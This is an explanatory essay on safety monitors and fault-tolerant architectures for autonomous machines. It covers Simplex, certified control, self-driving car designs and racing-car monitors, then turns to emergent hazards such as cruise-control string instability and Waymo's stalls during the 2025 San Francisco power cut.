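Lui Sha and colleagues proposed the Simplex architecture in 1994 for testing new controllers on machines where a mistake would be dangerous. A capable controller that engineers do not trust normally runs the machine, and a monitor switches between it and a simple controller that they do trust. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar arrangement in the Boeing 777. Its main controller is complex, and a second controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

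The monitor has to switch to the trusted controller while that controller can still prevent an accident. Let *S* be the set of safe states, in which the machine has not crashed or broken its operating limits. The recovery region *R* is the part of *S* from which the trusted controller can always regain control without leaving *S*. A car travelling at 30 metres per second, ten metres behind a stationary lorry, has not hit anything, so it is still in *S*, but it has already left *R* because it cannot brake in time.

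Suppose the motorway car approaches that lorry at 30 metres per second, and the trusted controller can only brake in a straight line, at 6 metres per second squared. Braking takes 900 / 12 = 75 metres. If the switch and the brakes together need half a second to act, the car travels another 15 metres first. For a speed *v*, a distance *d*, a delay *τ* and a deceleration *a*, the recovery region is

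*R* = {(*v*, *d*) | *d* ≥ *vτ* + *v*² / 2*a*}

and its boundary at this speed is 90 metres. If the monitor waits until 80 metres, the car has 65 metres left when the brakes act, and it hits the lorry at about 39 kilometres per hour.

Even at 90 metres, a monitor that checks only ten times a second would switch too late, because the car moves three metres between checks and the untrusted controller may be accelerating. If the controller can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, the car could be moving at 30.3 metres per second by the next check and need 91.7 metres to stop. With the three metres travelled between checks, the monitor has to switch at 94.7 metres.

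The recovery region also depends on assumptions about the road. If the surface is wet and the brakes slow the car at only 4 metres per second squared, a car that switches at 90 metres hits the lorry at 62 kilometres per hour. A trusted controller that could also change lanes would have a larger recovery region, so the monitor would interrupt the doer less often. But that controller would have to detect whether the next lane is free, which would make it more complex.

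### Simplex with neural networks

*The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of this idea on two machines with neural networks as the untrusted controllers. On each machine, one chip ran two separate software systems. One contained the network, and the other contained the monitor, the trusted controller and the only connection to the motors.

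The first machine was a Furuta pendulum, a rod that swings freely at the end of a motor-driven arm and falls over unless the motor keeps correcting it. Its state **x** consists of two angles and two speeds of rotation. No formula gives the exact recovery region, so the team approximated it from the inside with an ellipsoid,

**x**ᵀ*P***x** < 1

where *P* is a matrix chosen to make the ellipsoid as large as possible. The left-hand side is a single number that measures how close the rod is to falling. When it reaches 1, the monitor switches to the trusted controller, which stays in charge until the number is below 0.1. The gap between the two thresholds prevents the controllers from alternating rapidly.

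In a test with a strong push, the network drove the rod towards instability, and the monitor switched to the trusted controller, which recovered it. The monitor also checks that the network's output is fresh. In 10,000 measurements, the round trip through the network took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds, so the slowest came within 25 microseconds of missing the 4-millisecond deadline.

Strictly, the monitor should predict the next state, for the same reason that the car's monitor must switch at 94.7 metres rather than 90. Nesti and colleagues left out this prediction because computing time was short, the ellipsoid lies well inside the true region, and a single bad command never moved the rod beyond recovery in their tests. They also sampled the ellipsoid's boundary in simulation, varying the model's parameters by 5 per cent, and found no state from which recovery failed, though they note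 that sampling cannot guarantee that none exists.

The second machine, a small four-wheeled rover, has an end-to-end controller with a safety channel beside it. A laser scanner (LiDAR) measures the distance to the nearest object ahead and at 45 degrees to each side. One network turns these three distances into a speed and a rate of turn. The safety channel's monitor only compares the same distances with fixed thresholds. It limits the rover to 1.5 metres per second in the outermost of three zones and to 1 metre per second in the middle zone. In the innermost zone, it stops the rover until a person confirms that it may continue.

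The team tested the rover on a corridor course about 20 metres long with two bends. The rover stopped in time when driven at a wall at close to its top speed of 3 metres per second. When somebody threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond scan. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the monitor slowed the rover near the walls, and the rover finished the course.

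The team recorded no missed obstacles and no needless stops. However, it had kept the side zones narrow because wider ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide. It justified this partly by the network's normal top speed of 1 metre per second. The trusted part therefore relied on the untrusted network staying within that limit, which the simulated attack removed. One successful run at double speed is weak evidence that the side zones are wide enough.

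The monitor and the network share a chip, so a broken chip would disable both. Three of the seven authors are affiliated with the company that makes the software separating the two systems.

### Four designs for a self-driving car

The monitor, the trusted controller and the switch can fail too, so a car needs a more complex arrangement than the rover's. *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) describes four designs for a Level 4 motorway car, traces the consequences of each failure, and compares the designs numerically using assumed failure rates.

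All four designs end in a pair of identical, simple units that pass one set of commands to the steering and brakes. If neither unit has usable commands, the car carries out a stored minimal risk manoeuvre, such as slowing steadily to a stop. This is a last resort, because the stored manoeuvre does not reflect changes on the road since it was prepared. Drago and colleagues assume that it succeeds with a probability below one.

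#### Three channels and a vote

Triple modular redundancy has three complete driving channels, from sensors to commands, and no separate checker. The channels run different software to make common-cause failures less likely. Different programs rarely produce exactly the same path, so the voter that compares the channels accepts outputs that are close enough. This is called inexact voting. Suppose the voter treats braking commands within 0.5 metres per second squared of each other as equal. If the channels command 3.0, 3.2 and 0, it passes on one of the first two.

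Healthy channels can also disagree. If a broken-down van is ahead, one channel might brake, one might move left and one might move right. Each plan is safe, but there is no majority, so the car carries out the stored manoeuvre although nothing has failed. Averaging the plans would be worse, because a path midway between left and right leads into the van.

The vote is dangerous if two channels send the same wrong output and outvote the third. It is also dangerous if two channels have stopped sending output and the third sends a wrong one, because the voter then passes on the only output it has.

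#### Kopetz's four systems

Kopetz's design has a primary system that drives, a fallback system that continuously prepares a minimal risk manoeuvre, a monitoring system that checks both, and a decision system that chooses between them.

1. The primary and fallback systems send their commands to the monitoring system and to both halves of the decision system.
2. The monitoring system compares the commands with its own model of the surroundings.
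3. The decision system returns a copy of what it received, so that the monitoring system can compare it with its own copy and detect a Byzantine failure.
4. The decision system passes on the primary system's commands if the monitoring system has approved them, and the fallback system's if not.

TrustMotion's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4*, a supplier's account of the design, explains that the primary, monitoring and fallback systems may each fail in any way. Only the two halves of the decision system must fail in a limited way. Engineers can arrange this with lockstep processors, which run the same program in parallel and reveal a fault when their results differ. Wilfried Steiner, who wrote the account, reports that an exhaustive computer search of the possible failure scenarios showed the design to be safe. His company offers such analyses to clients. This kind of search can show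 that the logic connecting the units is sound, but it does not measure how reliably a real monitoring system recognises a pedestrian.

#### Two layers with their own checkers

In the layered design, the main driving unit and the unit that performs the minimal risk manoeuvre each have their own checker. The final selectors use the first layer's commands by default and switch to the second layer's when the first checker rejects a path. This design needs four complex units, one more than Kopetz's, but the car can lose one checker and still have a complete layer to bring it to a stop.

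#### Limits instead of verdicts

The supervisor in AD-EYE, which Naveen Mohan and Martin Törngren published in 2019, sets limits within which the main channel may act. It continuously updates these limits using a simplified view of the road and reports on the vehicle's state. If the main channel breaks the limits, a fallback takes control and follows paths that engineers have validated in advance.

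A speed limit is a simple example. If the supervisor can confirm only that the next 60 metres are clear, the highest permitted speed, with the brakes and delay from the lorry example, solves

*v*² / 12 + 0.5*v* = 60

which gives 24 metres per second. The main channel may choose any speed up to that, and the supervisor never has to find a path of its own.

The car can end up outside its limits through no fault of the main channel, for example when another driver cuts in 20 metres ahead and the gap is suddenly too small. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) addresses this problem in a closely related design. It distinguishes limits on the internal health of the main channel, which cover faults such as missing messages or a car that departs from its planned path, from limits on the traffic situation. When another driver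 creates the danger, the main channel can first carry out its own safety manoeuvre, and the supervisor takes over only if the main channel fails to do so. The supervisor has its own sensors, and the main channel checks for a regular signal that the supervisor is still working.

#### What happens when one unit fails

This table follows the failure analysis by Drago and colleagues.

| Design | Main unit goes silent | Main unit errs | Checker goes silent | Checker errs |
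|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three channels | The other two continue if they agree | The other two outvote it if they agree | There is no checker; if one voter stops, the other continues | The voters are simple enough that the model excludes wrong votes |
| Kopetz's four systems | Fallback system stops the car | Monitoring system rejects its commands and the fallback system stops the car | Car carries out the stored manoeuvre | A wrong rejection causes a needless stop; a wrong approval is harmless until the driving system also errs |
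| Two layers | Second layer stops the car | First checker rejects its commands and the second layer stops the car | Second layer stops the car | As in Kopetz's design |
| AD-EYE | Fallback stops the car | It breaks the limits and the fallback stops the car | Car carries out the stored manoeuvre | Limits that are too tight cause a needless stop; limits that are too loose are harmless until the main channel also errs |

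The layered design best handles a checker that stops producing output. In Kopetz's design, if the monitoring system is lost, the decision system cannot use either of the two driving systems, even though both still work, because nothing has approved their commands.

The designs also differ in how they protect the car from a faulty fallback. In Kopetz's design, the monitoring system checks the fallback system's commands, and in the layered design, the second layer has its own checker. AD-EYE has no such check, so if the main channel is out of action and the fallback chooses an unsafe path, the car follows it. If the fallback fails first, the main unit in both Kopetz's design and AD-EYE stops the car while it still can. In the model of the layered design, the car keeps driving. This avoids a stop, but leaves only the stored manoeuvre if the first layer then fails.

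A checker that wrongly approves unsafe paths has a dormant fault, which nobody will notice as long as the doer proposes only safe paths. Engineers therefore have to test the checker with unsafe paths. Fog can also cause both units to err at the same time.

### Faults in a driverless racing car

*HALO* (Harder, Kulkarni and Behl, 2025) reports how four safety monitors performed alongside the driving software of a full-size driverless racing car. The car ran on the tracks at Indianapolis and Las Vegas in the Indy Autonomous Challenge, a competition for university teams whose cars can reach about 280 kilometres per hour. It had no second driving channel, so each monitor had a substitute to switch to or a way of stopping the car when particular faults occurred.

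The team published recordings of three incidents. In the first, the car combined satellite positions with other measurements to estimate its position 100 times a second. The estimate's uncertainty (variance) rose above the limit, which corresponds to an error of about 35 centimetres. The satellite positions alone were still accurate, so the monitor switched to them. The car slowed down because they arrived only 20 times a second.

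In the second incident, the program that selected the best position crashed. Each important program regularly sends a signal called a heartbeat to show that it is still running. After 500 milliseconds without a heartbeat from this program, another monitor began to pass on position data itself. At 40 metres per second, a typical racing speed, the car covers 20 metres in that time. When the program that calculated the position also crashed, the monitor had no position data to pass on and brought the car to a gradual stop.

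The third incident happened during overtaking. The rules required the car to be 30 metres ahead before moving back in front of its opponent. The perception software several times lost track of the opponent or reported that it was safely behind when it was still in front. A program that acted on each reading would have steered into the other car's path. The monitor required a minimum number of the most recent readings to show a sufficient gap, so the car waited until the readings consistently placed the opponent about 53 metres behind.

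How the car stops depends on what still works. Normally, one program reduces the target speed to zero. If that program has crashed, the monitor sends the zero target directly to the speed controller. If the speed controller has also crashed, the monitor sends a moderate braking command. If the link to the brakes has failed, the only option left is to shut off the engine. The team avoids locking the brakes because that can make the car spin at high speed.

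These recordings show that the monitors worked on a real vehicle on three occasions. Harder and colleagues had too little track time to test each monitor rigorously, and they made no comparison runs without the monitors. Their design assumes that the monitors work, although two of them check each other's heartbeat signals. The monitors also have no independent way to sense the track. The overtaking monitor smooths out brief errors in the distances that the perception software reports, but it would not detect a second opponent that the software never detected.

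### Can the checker be simpler than the doer?

Instruments measure the state of an aircraft or a pendulum directly, so the controller is the complicated part, whereas in a car it is perception. A checker that compares a three-second path with the positions of 20 vehicles at 30 moments needs only 600 distance calculations, far fewer than the search for a good path among thousands. But the checker has to know where the vehicles are and whether anything else is on the road. If it takes this information from the doer's object list and the list omits a pedestrian, it can approve a path through that pedestrian.

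Jackson and colleagues argue that a checker should be simple enough to verify, should prevent collisions in ordinary conditions, and should intervene only when necessary. They at first considered giving the checker a simpler perception system of its own, but came to think that such a checker could have any two of these properties but not all three.

Falling snow makes a simple checker hard to design because snowflakes reflect a laser scanner's beams. If the checker brakes only when at least 10 per cent of the beams hit something nearby, it can miss a motorcycle that blocks fewer. If engineers lower the threshold, snowflakes stop the car. They can add a program that distinguishes snowflakes from obstacles, but then they have to verify that program too. The problem is worse with cameras, because the checker would probably need a neural network.

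Automatic emergency braking, which many cars have, can work with radar alone, but it may act too late to prevent a collision. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for keeping safe distances, can judge a situation more accurately, but it relies on the car's full perception system, which is hard to verify. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends keeping machine learning out of the guards that trigger a recovery, because these guards need more assurance than the learned sensor they watch, and machine learning may make their behaviour unverifiable. Törngren and colleagues expect that a simpler, more defensive supervisor cannot make up for all the weaknesses of the main channel's perception, and they warn that its false alarms could create new hazards.

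#### Checking evidence instead of finding it

Jackson and colleagues propose to make the doer prove its case. In their design, certified control, the doer sends the checker a certificate along with each proposed action. To continue straight ahead, for example, it sends a selection of laser readings as evidence that the lane is clear. The scanner signs each reading electronically, so the doer can leave readings out but cannot invent them. The checker tests whether

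- every reading comes from beyond the car's stopping distance,
- the readings extend across the full width and height of the lane, and
- the gaps between neighbouring readings are smaller than a set limit.

A laser reading from 100 metres away shows that nothing blocked the beam up to that point. If enough such readings cover the lane, no obstacle larger than the gaps between them can be within the stopping distance.

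This check would catch the missing pedestrian. Suppose the car needs 90 metres to stop, the pedestrian is 80 metres ahead, and the largest permitted gap is 20 centimetres. If the certificate includes the laser readings from the pedestrian, those readings fall within the stopping distance. If the doer misclassifies the pedestrian as snow and omits the readings, the certificate has a gap about half a metre wide, which is over the limit. The checker rejects the certificate in both cases, without having to recognise a person.

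The team built this for a one-tenth-scale model car. In a test that used confetti as snow, the doer left out the readings from the confetti, and the checker accepted the certificate because the remaining readings were dense enough. The researchers then changed the doer to ignore plastic cables too, which represented fallen branches, and the checker rejected the certificate. They proved by hand that the checker's code was correct and used an automatic prover to confirm the geometric argument for up to 100 readings.

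The checker had 32 lines of code, and the doer's part of the task had 2,162. This ratio of nearly 70 to one exaggerates the difference in effort, because 2,064 of the doer's lines belong to two general-purpose software libraries. The team needed only 98 other lines to generate a certificate, about three times as many as to check one. The larger ratio is still relevant to verification, because engineers would also have to trust the library code if the checker had to filter out snow itself.

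The method has limits on a motorway. A scanner whose beams are two degrees apart vertically leaves gaps of about three metres at 90 metres, enough to miss a car. The certificate needs readings from beyond the stopping distance, but beams that point above an empty road may not return at all. Jackson and colleagues add that the checker cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and that a tall but very thin object can fit between the readings. A bug in the doer can also cause a needless intervention by producing a bad certificate for a safe action.

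They also assume that a logical argument can justify the doer's design, which they contrast with end-to-end learning. An end-to-end network outputs a path without a justification, but a separate program could perhaps collect the laser readings for that path, since the check does not depend on how the doer found it. This would work for checking whether something solid is in the way. It is harder to see what readings could certify that a pedestrian on the hard shoulder will stay there.

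#### Accepting needless stops

Another approach is to accept that a simple checker will sometimes be wrong and design it to err on the side of caution. The rover's monitor does this with three distances and a few thresholds. A less crude version uses an occupancy grid, which divides the road into small cells and records whether each is free or occupied. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) refers to an earlier proposal by the same researchers for a perception monitor of this kind. Such a monitor doesn't need a definition of a person because it only has to detect that something is there, but this also means it may stop the car for a harmless object such as a paper bag.

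Even very rare mistakes by a checker add up, as false alarms from an out-of-distribution detector do. If a checker runs ten times a second and wrongly rejects one safe path in a million, a car that stops at each rejection and drives 300 hours a year will make about 11 needless stops in that year.

Needless stops are also hard to identify. If the checker intervenes and no accident follows, it may have prevented one, or there may have been no danger. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) treats the checker as a classifier with two possible answers, allow and intervene. Engineers determine the right answer for each case using a rule that does not depend on the checker's score. They can also record simulated drives and replay them with the checker switched on, because its intervention may change or remove the accident they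 want to study.

A needless stop is an inconvenience in a corridor, but it can cause a collision in a tunnel or the left lane of a motorway. A cautious checker is therefore easier to justify if it has milder responses than stopping. The rover's outer zones only reduce its speed, and AD-EYE's limits could do the same for a car. If spray hides everything beyond 60 metres, the supervisor can lower the speed limit from 30 to 24 metres per second until the view clears, so a needless intervention delays the passengers by only a few seconds.

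## Can intended behaviour emerge from separate units without harmful behaviour emerging too?

When spray makes one car slow from 30 to 24 metres per second, the car behind has to slow down too. If every car in the line brakes slightly harder than the one ahead, the traffic further back may stop completely. The jam is a property of the whole line, and it can form without any car failing or breaking its specification. Engineers call such behaviour emergent. They also use the word for behaviour they want, such as a group of computers keeping a common time even though one of their clocks is wrong.

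### What counts as emergent

In *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*, Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues call a phenomenon of a whole emergent if it is of a new kind, meaning that explaining it takes concepts that do not apply to an isolated part. Otherwise it is resultant. A car's mass is resultant because each part also has mass, while a traffic jam is emergent because a car alone on the road cannot form one.

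Under some other definitions, behaviour is emergent if it surprises an observer who knows the rules for the parts but does not see how they produce it. Stepney, Polack and Turner reject this test in *Engineering Emergence* because it depends on the observer's ignorance. They use the example of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, where a pattern called the glider travels diagonally across the grid. If surprise were the test, the glider would be emergent only the first time somebody saw it. They instead consider behaviour emergent if a description of the whole needs different concepts from a description of the parts. The glider meets this test because it moves, while the game's rules describe only stationary cells.

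Rushby offers a third view in *On Emergent Misbehavior*. He suspects that the idea of emergence is "more glitter than substance", and argues that a property counts as emergent until somebody explains how the parts produce it, and then becomes resultant.

Deadlock shows how the definitions of emergence differ. In a booking system, one program reserves the customer's money and then the seat, and another reserves the seat and then the money. Each works correctly when it runs only with copies of itself. When both run together, the first may hold the money while the second holds the seat, and each then waits forever for the other. By Rushby's account, deadlock stopped being emergent once programmers could explain it, in about 1970. Kopetz and colleagues still consider it emergent, because neither program can wait forever by itself.

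The definition by Kopetz and colleagues is more useful for design because it does not depend on whether anybody expected the behaviour. But it is broad enough to include most functions of a car. Stepney and colleagues count a computer's memory as emergent on similar grounds, because it arises from connections between logic gates. Knowing that a behaviour is emergent therefore does not help a designer decide whether to worry about it. Kopetz and colleagues also ask whether the designers expected the behaviour and whether it helps or harms the system's purpose.

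| | Beneficial | Detrimental |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | The aim of the design, such as a common time | A known hazard that design rules can prevent, such as deadlock today |
| Unexpected | A pleasant surprise | The dangerous case, such as deadlock when it first appeared |

Emergent intended behaviour belongs in the top left cell. Deadlock moved from the bottom row to the top row once programmers understood it. They can now prevent it, for example by making every program reserve resources in the same order.

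### Four clocks that keep a common time

The timetable of the Time-Triggered Architecture works only if its computers agree on the time, even when one of their clocks is faulty. Each computer calculates a common time from the readings of all the clocks and corrects its own clock to match. As with other arbitrary failures, tolerating *k* faulty clocks requires at least 3*k* + 1 clocks in total, or four for a single fault.

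A common calculation discards the *k* highest and *k* lowest clock readings and averages the rest. Suppose clocks A, B and C are healthy and run 0, 2 and 4 microseconds fast, while D is faulty and sends different readings to different receivers.

| Computer | Readings, in microseconds fast | Readings it keeps | Corrected clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 2, 4 and 100 from D | 2 and 4 | 3 |
| B | 0, 2, 4 and 100 from D | 2 and 4 | 3 |
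| C | 0, 2, 4 and −100 from D | 0 and 2 | 1 |

The healthy clocks were up to four microseconds apart and are now two apart, despite D's contradictory messages. In general, if the healthy readings are *a* ≤ *b* ≤ *c*, every computer's average lies between (*a* + *b*)/2 and (*b* + *c*)/2 whatever D sends, so the averages differ by at most (*c* − *a*)/2, half the original gap.

With only A, C and D, each computer would keep just the middle reading. D could send A a value below A's own and C a value above C's own. A and C would then each find their own reading in the middle and leave their clocks unchanged, so the two healthy clocks would drift further apart in every round.

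With four clocks, the gap between healthy clocks stays bounded. If two healthy clocks drift apart by at most *d* between corrections, and each correction halves the gap, the gap settles at no more than 2*d*. If their rates differ by 100 parts per million and they are corrected every 2.5 milliseconds, this limit is half a microsecond, plus any error in reading the clocks.

The common time survives the failure of any one clock, which no single clock can do, so it is emergent by the definition of Kopetz and colleagues. Engineers can rely on it because they have a proof that covers a stated number of faults. Removing central control would not have been enough to produce it. Stepney and colleagues call that "more a recipe for anarchy than for emergence", and point out that living things became robust through millions of years of evolution.

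### How much freedom to leave the parts

The group of clocks constrains its members through the common time, which changes the count each clock shows but cannot change how fast its crystal vibrates. That rate depends on the crystal's size and temperature.

Philosophers call the influence of a whole on its parts downward causation, and they disagree about whether it exists. Jaegwon Kim argued that when causes at the level of the parts compete with causes at the level of the whole, the lower-level causes always override the higher-level ones. Kopetz and colleagues reply that the two levels don't compete when they restrict different things, as in a clock. Stepney and colleagues think the dispute matters little to engineers, who have to arrange the parts so that the whole behaves correctly, whichever account is right.

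Designers have to decide how much the whole should constrain its parts. Kopetz and colleagues argue that a control hierarchy breaks down at both extremes. An upper level that determines everything has to handle every detail of the parts, so the hierarchy no longer simplifies anything. If the upper level determines nothing, the parts may behave chaotically. They compare the right balance to a conductor who sets the tempo and leaves the interpretation to the musicians. Koestler's holon needs the same balance, and ADACOR adjusts it whenever a machine breaks.

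The clock example suggests a more specific rule, which is to constrain only what the units have to agree on. This is easy to identify for clocks but far less obvious for a line of cars, where it is how strongly each car reacts to the one ahead.

### Does emergence need a causal loop?

Synchronised clocks form a loop, because their readings determine the common time and the common time corrects the clocks. Kopetz and colleagues conjecture that emergence is likely wherever parts form a whole that constrains them. They also see such loops in deadlock, flocks of birds and traffic jams. If every case of emergence needed a loop, designers could search for harmful emergence by looking for loops in their plans.

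The conjecture by Kopetz and colleagues leaves room for emergence without a loop. They say that emergence can also come from a cascade, in which a change in one part sets off changes in many others, as in an avalanche or an epidemic, and they allow for further mechanisms that nobody has identified. Their own example of the transistor does not fit the loop explanation well, because its effect comes from the arrangement of impurity atoms in a crystal and they describe no loop in it.

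Kopetz and colleagues say the Game of Life contains a loop because each round starts from the pattern left by the previous one. By that standard, almost any process that continues over time contains a loop.

Designers should not look only for loops of influence between units, because harmful behaviour can emerge without them. In a line of cars on an open road, each car reacts only to the car ahead, so influence travels only backwards along the line, but a small slowdown can still grow into a jam.

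### Influence through the environment

When one car in a line slows down, the next detects this with its radar, so the cars affect one another without exchanging messages. Kopetz and colleagues call this a stigmergic flow of information, meaning that one machine changes the physical environment and another senses the change. They call the flow a hidden channel if the sender is unaware of it and the designers left it out of their models. Partitions, guardians and contracts protect declared interfaces, so a hidden channel bypasses all three.

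Units inside one car can affect each other in this way too. The braking and steering units may have separate computers and power supplies, but they act through the same tyres. If the tyres can provide 8 metres per second squared in total, the braking *b* and the sideways acceleration *s* have to satisfy roughly

*b*² + *s*² ≤ 8²

A turn that takes 5.3 metres per second squared leaves only 6 for braking. The car then needs 75 metres to stop from 30 metres per second, compared with 56 metres on a straight road, even though both units work correctly.

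Rushby makes the same point with Concorde's tyres and fuel tanks. In the crash of 2000, a piece of a burst tyre hit the wing and a fuel tank ruptured. Engineers can block unintended paths through memory, processors and networks, but the parts of a machine can still affect each other physically.

### Disturbances that grow from car to car

Adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead by adjusting a car's speed. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. A line of vehicles is string stable if a disturbance shrinks as it passes from one to the next. Suppose the speed of the car ahead rises and falls at a steady frequency *ω*, and let Γ(*ω*) be the ratio of the following car's speed variation to that of the car ahead.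 For identical cars, the condition is

|Γ(*ω*)| ≤ 1 for every *ω*

If the disturbance instead grows by 10 per cent at each car, it is 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times as large after ten cars. A slowdown of 10 kilometres per hour would grow to 26 kilometres per hour by then, and to 67 after twenty cars.

The researchers drove each model behind another car and fitted an equation to its behaviour:

acceleration = *k*₁(gap − *η* − *t*ₕ*v*) + *k*₂(speed of the car ahead − *v*)

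Here *v* is the car's own speed, *η* is the gap it would leave at a standstill, and *t*ₕ is the extra gap in seconds of driving. The constants *k*₁ and *k*₂ describe how strongly the car corrects its distance and its speed. In the fitted models, the car receives its measurements of the gap and the car ahead 0.15 to 0.99 seconds late.

Gunter and colleagues found all seven models unstable at both the shortest and the longest following distance. None was close to the limit. Without any delay, the equation is string stable only if

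*k*₁*t*ₕ² + 2*k*₂*t*ₕ ≥ 2

and the fitted values give between 0.3 and 0.9. Delay makes the condition stricter. For one of the models at its shortest distance, the worst disturbance is a speed variation that repeats about every 35 seconds. It grows by about 28 per cent per car. Without the delay, the worst growth would be 13 per cent.

The team then put seven cars of this model in a line behind an automated lead car, at 81 kilometres per hour. The lead car slowed to 71. Each follower braked harder than the one before, and the last fell below 40, the minimum speed for its cruise control, so the system handed control back to the driver. The drop in speed had roughly quadrupled along the line, growing by an average of about 23 per cent per car. In a simulation with the fitted equation, the last car slowed only to about 54, so the two-car test underestimated how much the drop would grow in a line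 of eight.

These were driver-assistance systems from 2018, and a Level 4 car may behave differently. The experiment also doesn't show that cruise control makes traffic worse, because human drivers cause such jams too and Gunter and colleagues did not compare the two. In an earlier study of a single electric car, *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) also found the system unstable, but calculated that moderately long lines of cars would still damp some disturbances. The two results are compatible because Γ depends on frequency, and a car can amplify slow changes in speed while smoothing out quick ones.

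Engineers can address this hazard one car at a time by adding the limit on Γ to each car's contract and testing it with a single car following another. If every car meets the limit, disturbances cannot grow along the line, but the cars take up more road space. With the same *k*₁ and *k*₂, and even without delay, the tested model would need a gap of about 2.5 seconds instead of 0.8, which adds 37 metres between cars at 81 kilometres per hour. Cars that exchange data by radio can follow more closely, and researchers have shown in experiments that they can be string stable, but no such system was on sale when Gunter and colleagues wrote.

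### Waymo's cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service there, programs its cars to treat a junction with dark signals as one where everyone stops and takes turns. When a car's software is uncertain whether to proceed, it requests confirmation from a remote employee and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks out of caution when its service was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

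The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests for confirmation arrived faster than usual and formed a backlog. According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission, the first signals failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal and answers took longer. Some cars stood at junctions while they waited, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 pm.

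In an invented example, ten employees each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 requests a minute. Cars wait only briefly when 15 requests arrive each minute, but at 25 the queue grows by five every minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting and the next one to ask has to wait 15 minutes, even though each request still makes its own car safer, as its designers intended.

The cars were uncertain for the same reason and relied on the same people to resolve it, so their requests did not arrive independently. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, similarly said in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* that the number of vehicles overwhelmed the capacity to respond. Waiting cars may also have caused congestion that made more cars stop. Kopetz and colleagues describe a similar loop in factory alarm systems,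 where one serious fault sets off so many alarms that the network slows down. When the senders receive no acknowledgement in time, they resend their alarms, which slows the network further.

The harm the cars did is harder to measure. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of them drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo notes that the total includes stops for other reasons, such as ordinary congestion. It treats the corresponding figures in its quarterly reports as confidential, so the public cannot compare this total with a normal day's.

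Waymo told the regulator that it knew of two cases in which emergency workers had to move a car. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a company representative had earlier acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles. All these figures come from the company, which has an interest in how the event looks.

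Waymo has since added an automatic alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. Both measures act on the whole fleet, where the problem arose. Under the second, cars cross some dark junctions without the human check that the company once thought necessary. A different shared event, such as a flood, could still cause a surge in requests that neither measure was designed to handle.

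### Looking for harmful emergence in the design

Kopetz and colleagues recommend that designers map every planned flow of information, including flows through the environment and people, and look for loops and cascades. For Waymo's fleet, such a map would have included the remote employees and might have led designers to consider what happens when hundreds of cars contact them at once. The method requires a full description of each unit, but designers often buy units from other companies, and the interface specification leaves out details of how the unit works internally.

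Rushby attributes emergent misbehaviour to ignorance, which may concern the requirements, the behaviour of the units or their interactions. For interactions, he describes the problem in the notation of formal proof:

A‖B ⊢ P and A‖C ⊢ Q, but A‖B‖C ⊬ P

A property that two units guarantee together can fail when a third unit runs alongside them. For example, a car's planning and braking units can guarantee a stop within 56 metres, and its planning and steering units can guarantee that it follows a bend. When all three work in the bend, the car needs 75 metres to stop because braking and steering share the tyres' grip.

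The cruise control tests show how a manufacturer can be unaware of a requirement. It can prove that each car keeps a safe distance without ever asking whether disturbances grow along a line of cars, because that question doesn't apply to a single car.

Rushby cites a proposal for reducing designers' ignorance of a system. The designers rate their ignorance of each component from low to high, then combine the ratings for the whole system. If the result is too high, they replace the component they understand least with a simpler one that they understand better. The ratings can only reflect gaps in understanding that the designers suspect.

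Simulation can reveal interactions that are hard to work out on paper, but only if the model includes them. A simulation of dark junctions that assumed an instant answer to every request would have shown no backlog, however many cars there were. DNV's *Reductionism vs Systems approach*, an essay from a company that certifies ships and industrial systems, argues that engineers should model the parts, the environment, the relationships and the processes at several levels of detail. It gives good reasons why a search for component failures misses hazards that arise when every part meets its specification, but no example of the recommended models finding such a hazard in advance. It also accepts that success depends on how thoroughly engineers apply the models.

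### Detecting it and limiting the damage

Since designers cannot find every harmful interaction in advance, Kopetz and colleagues propose an independent monitor that compares the actual state of the whole system with the intended one. Emergent behaviour takes time to develop, so the monitor may detect it early enough to act. The monitor is also kept simple because it does not have to model the processes that led to the actual state.

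Kopetz and colleagues use the example of the Flash Crash of May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index fell by about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes. They believe a monitor could have prevented it by watching a few indicators and stopping trade within a millisecond, without any knowledge of the trading programs. Nobody has tested this claim. Investigators could not reconstruct the crash because they lacked an exact record of the order of events, so Kopetz and colleagues also want systems to log events with precise times.

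Such a monitor has to measure the right quantity. The length of the request queue is an obvious choice after the San Francisco power cut, but may not have been before it. The monitor also has to observe the whole system. The last car in the cruise control test could detect only that the car ahead was braking hard, which also happens in ordinary traffic. Finally, the monitor needs a safe response. A stock market can safely halt trading, but stopping every car in a city would block the streets.

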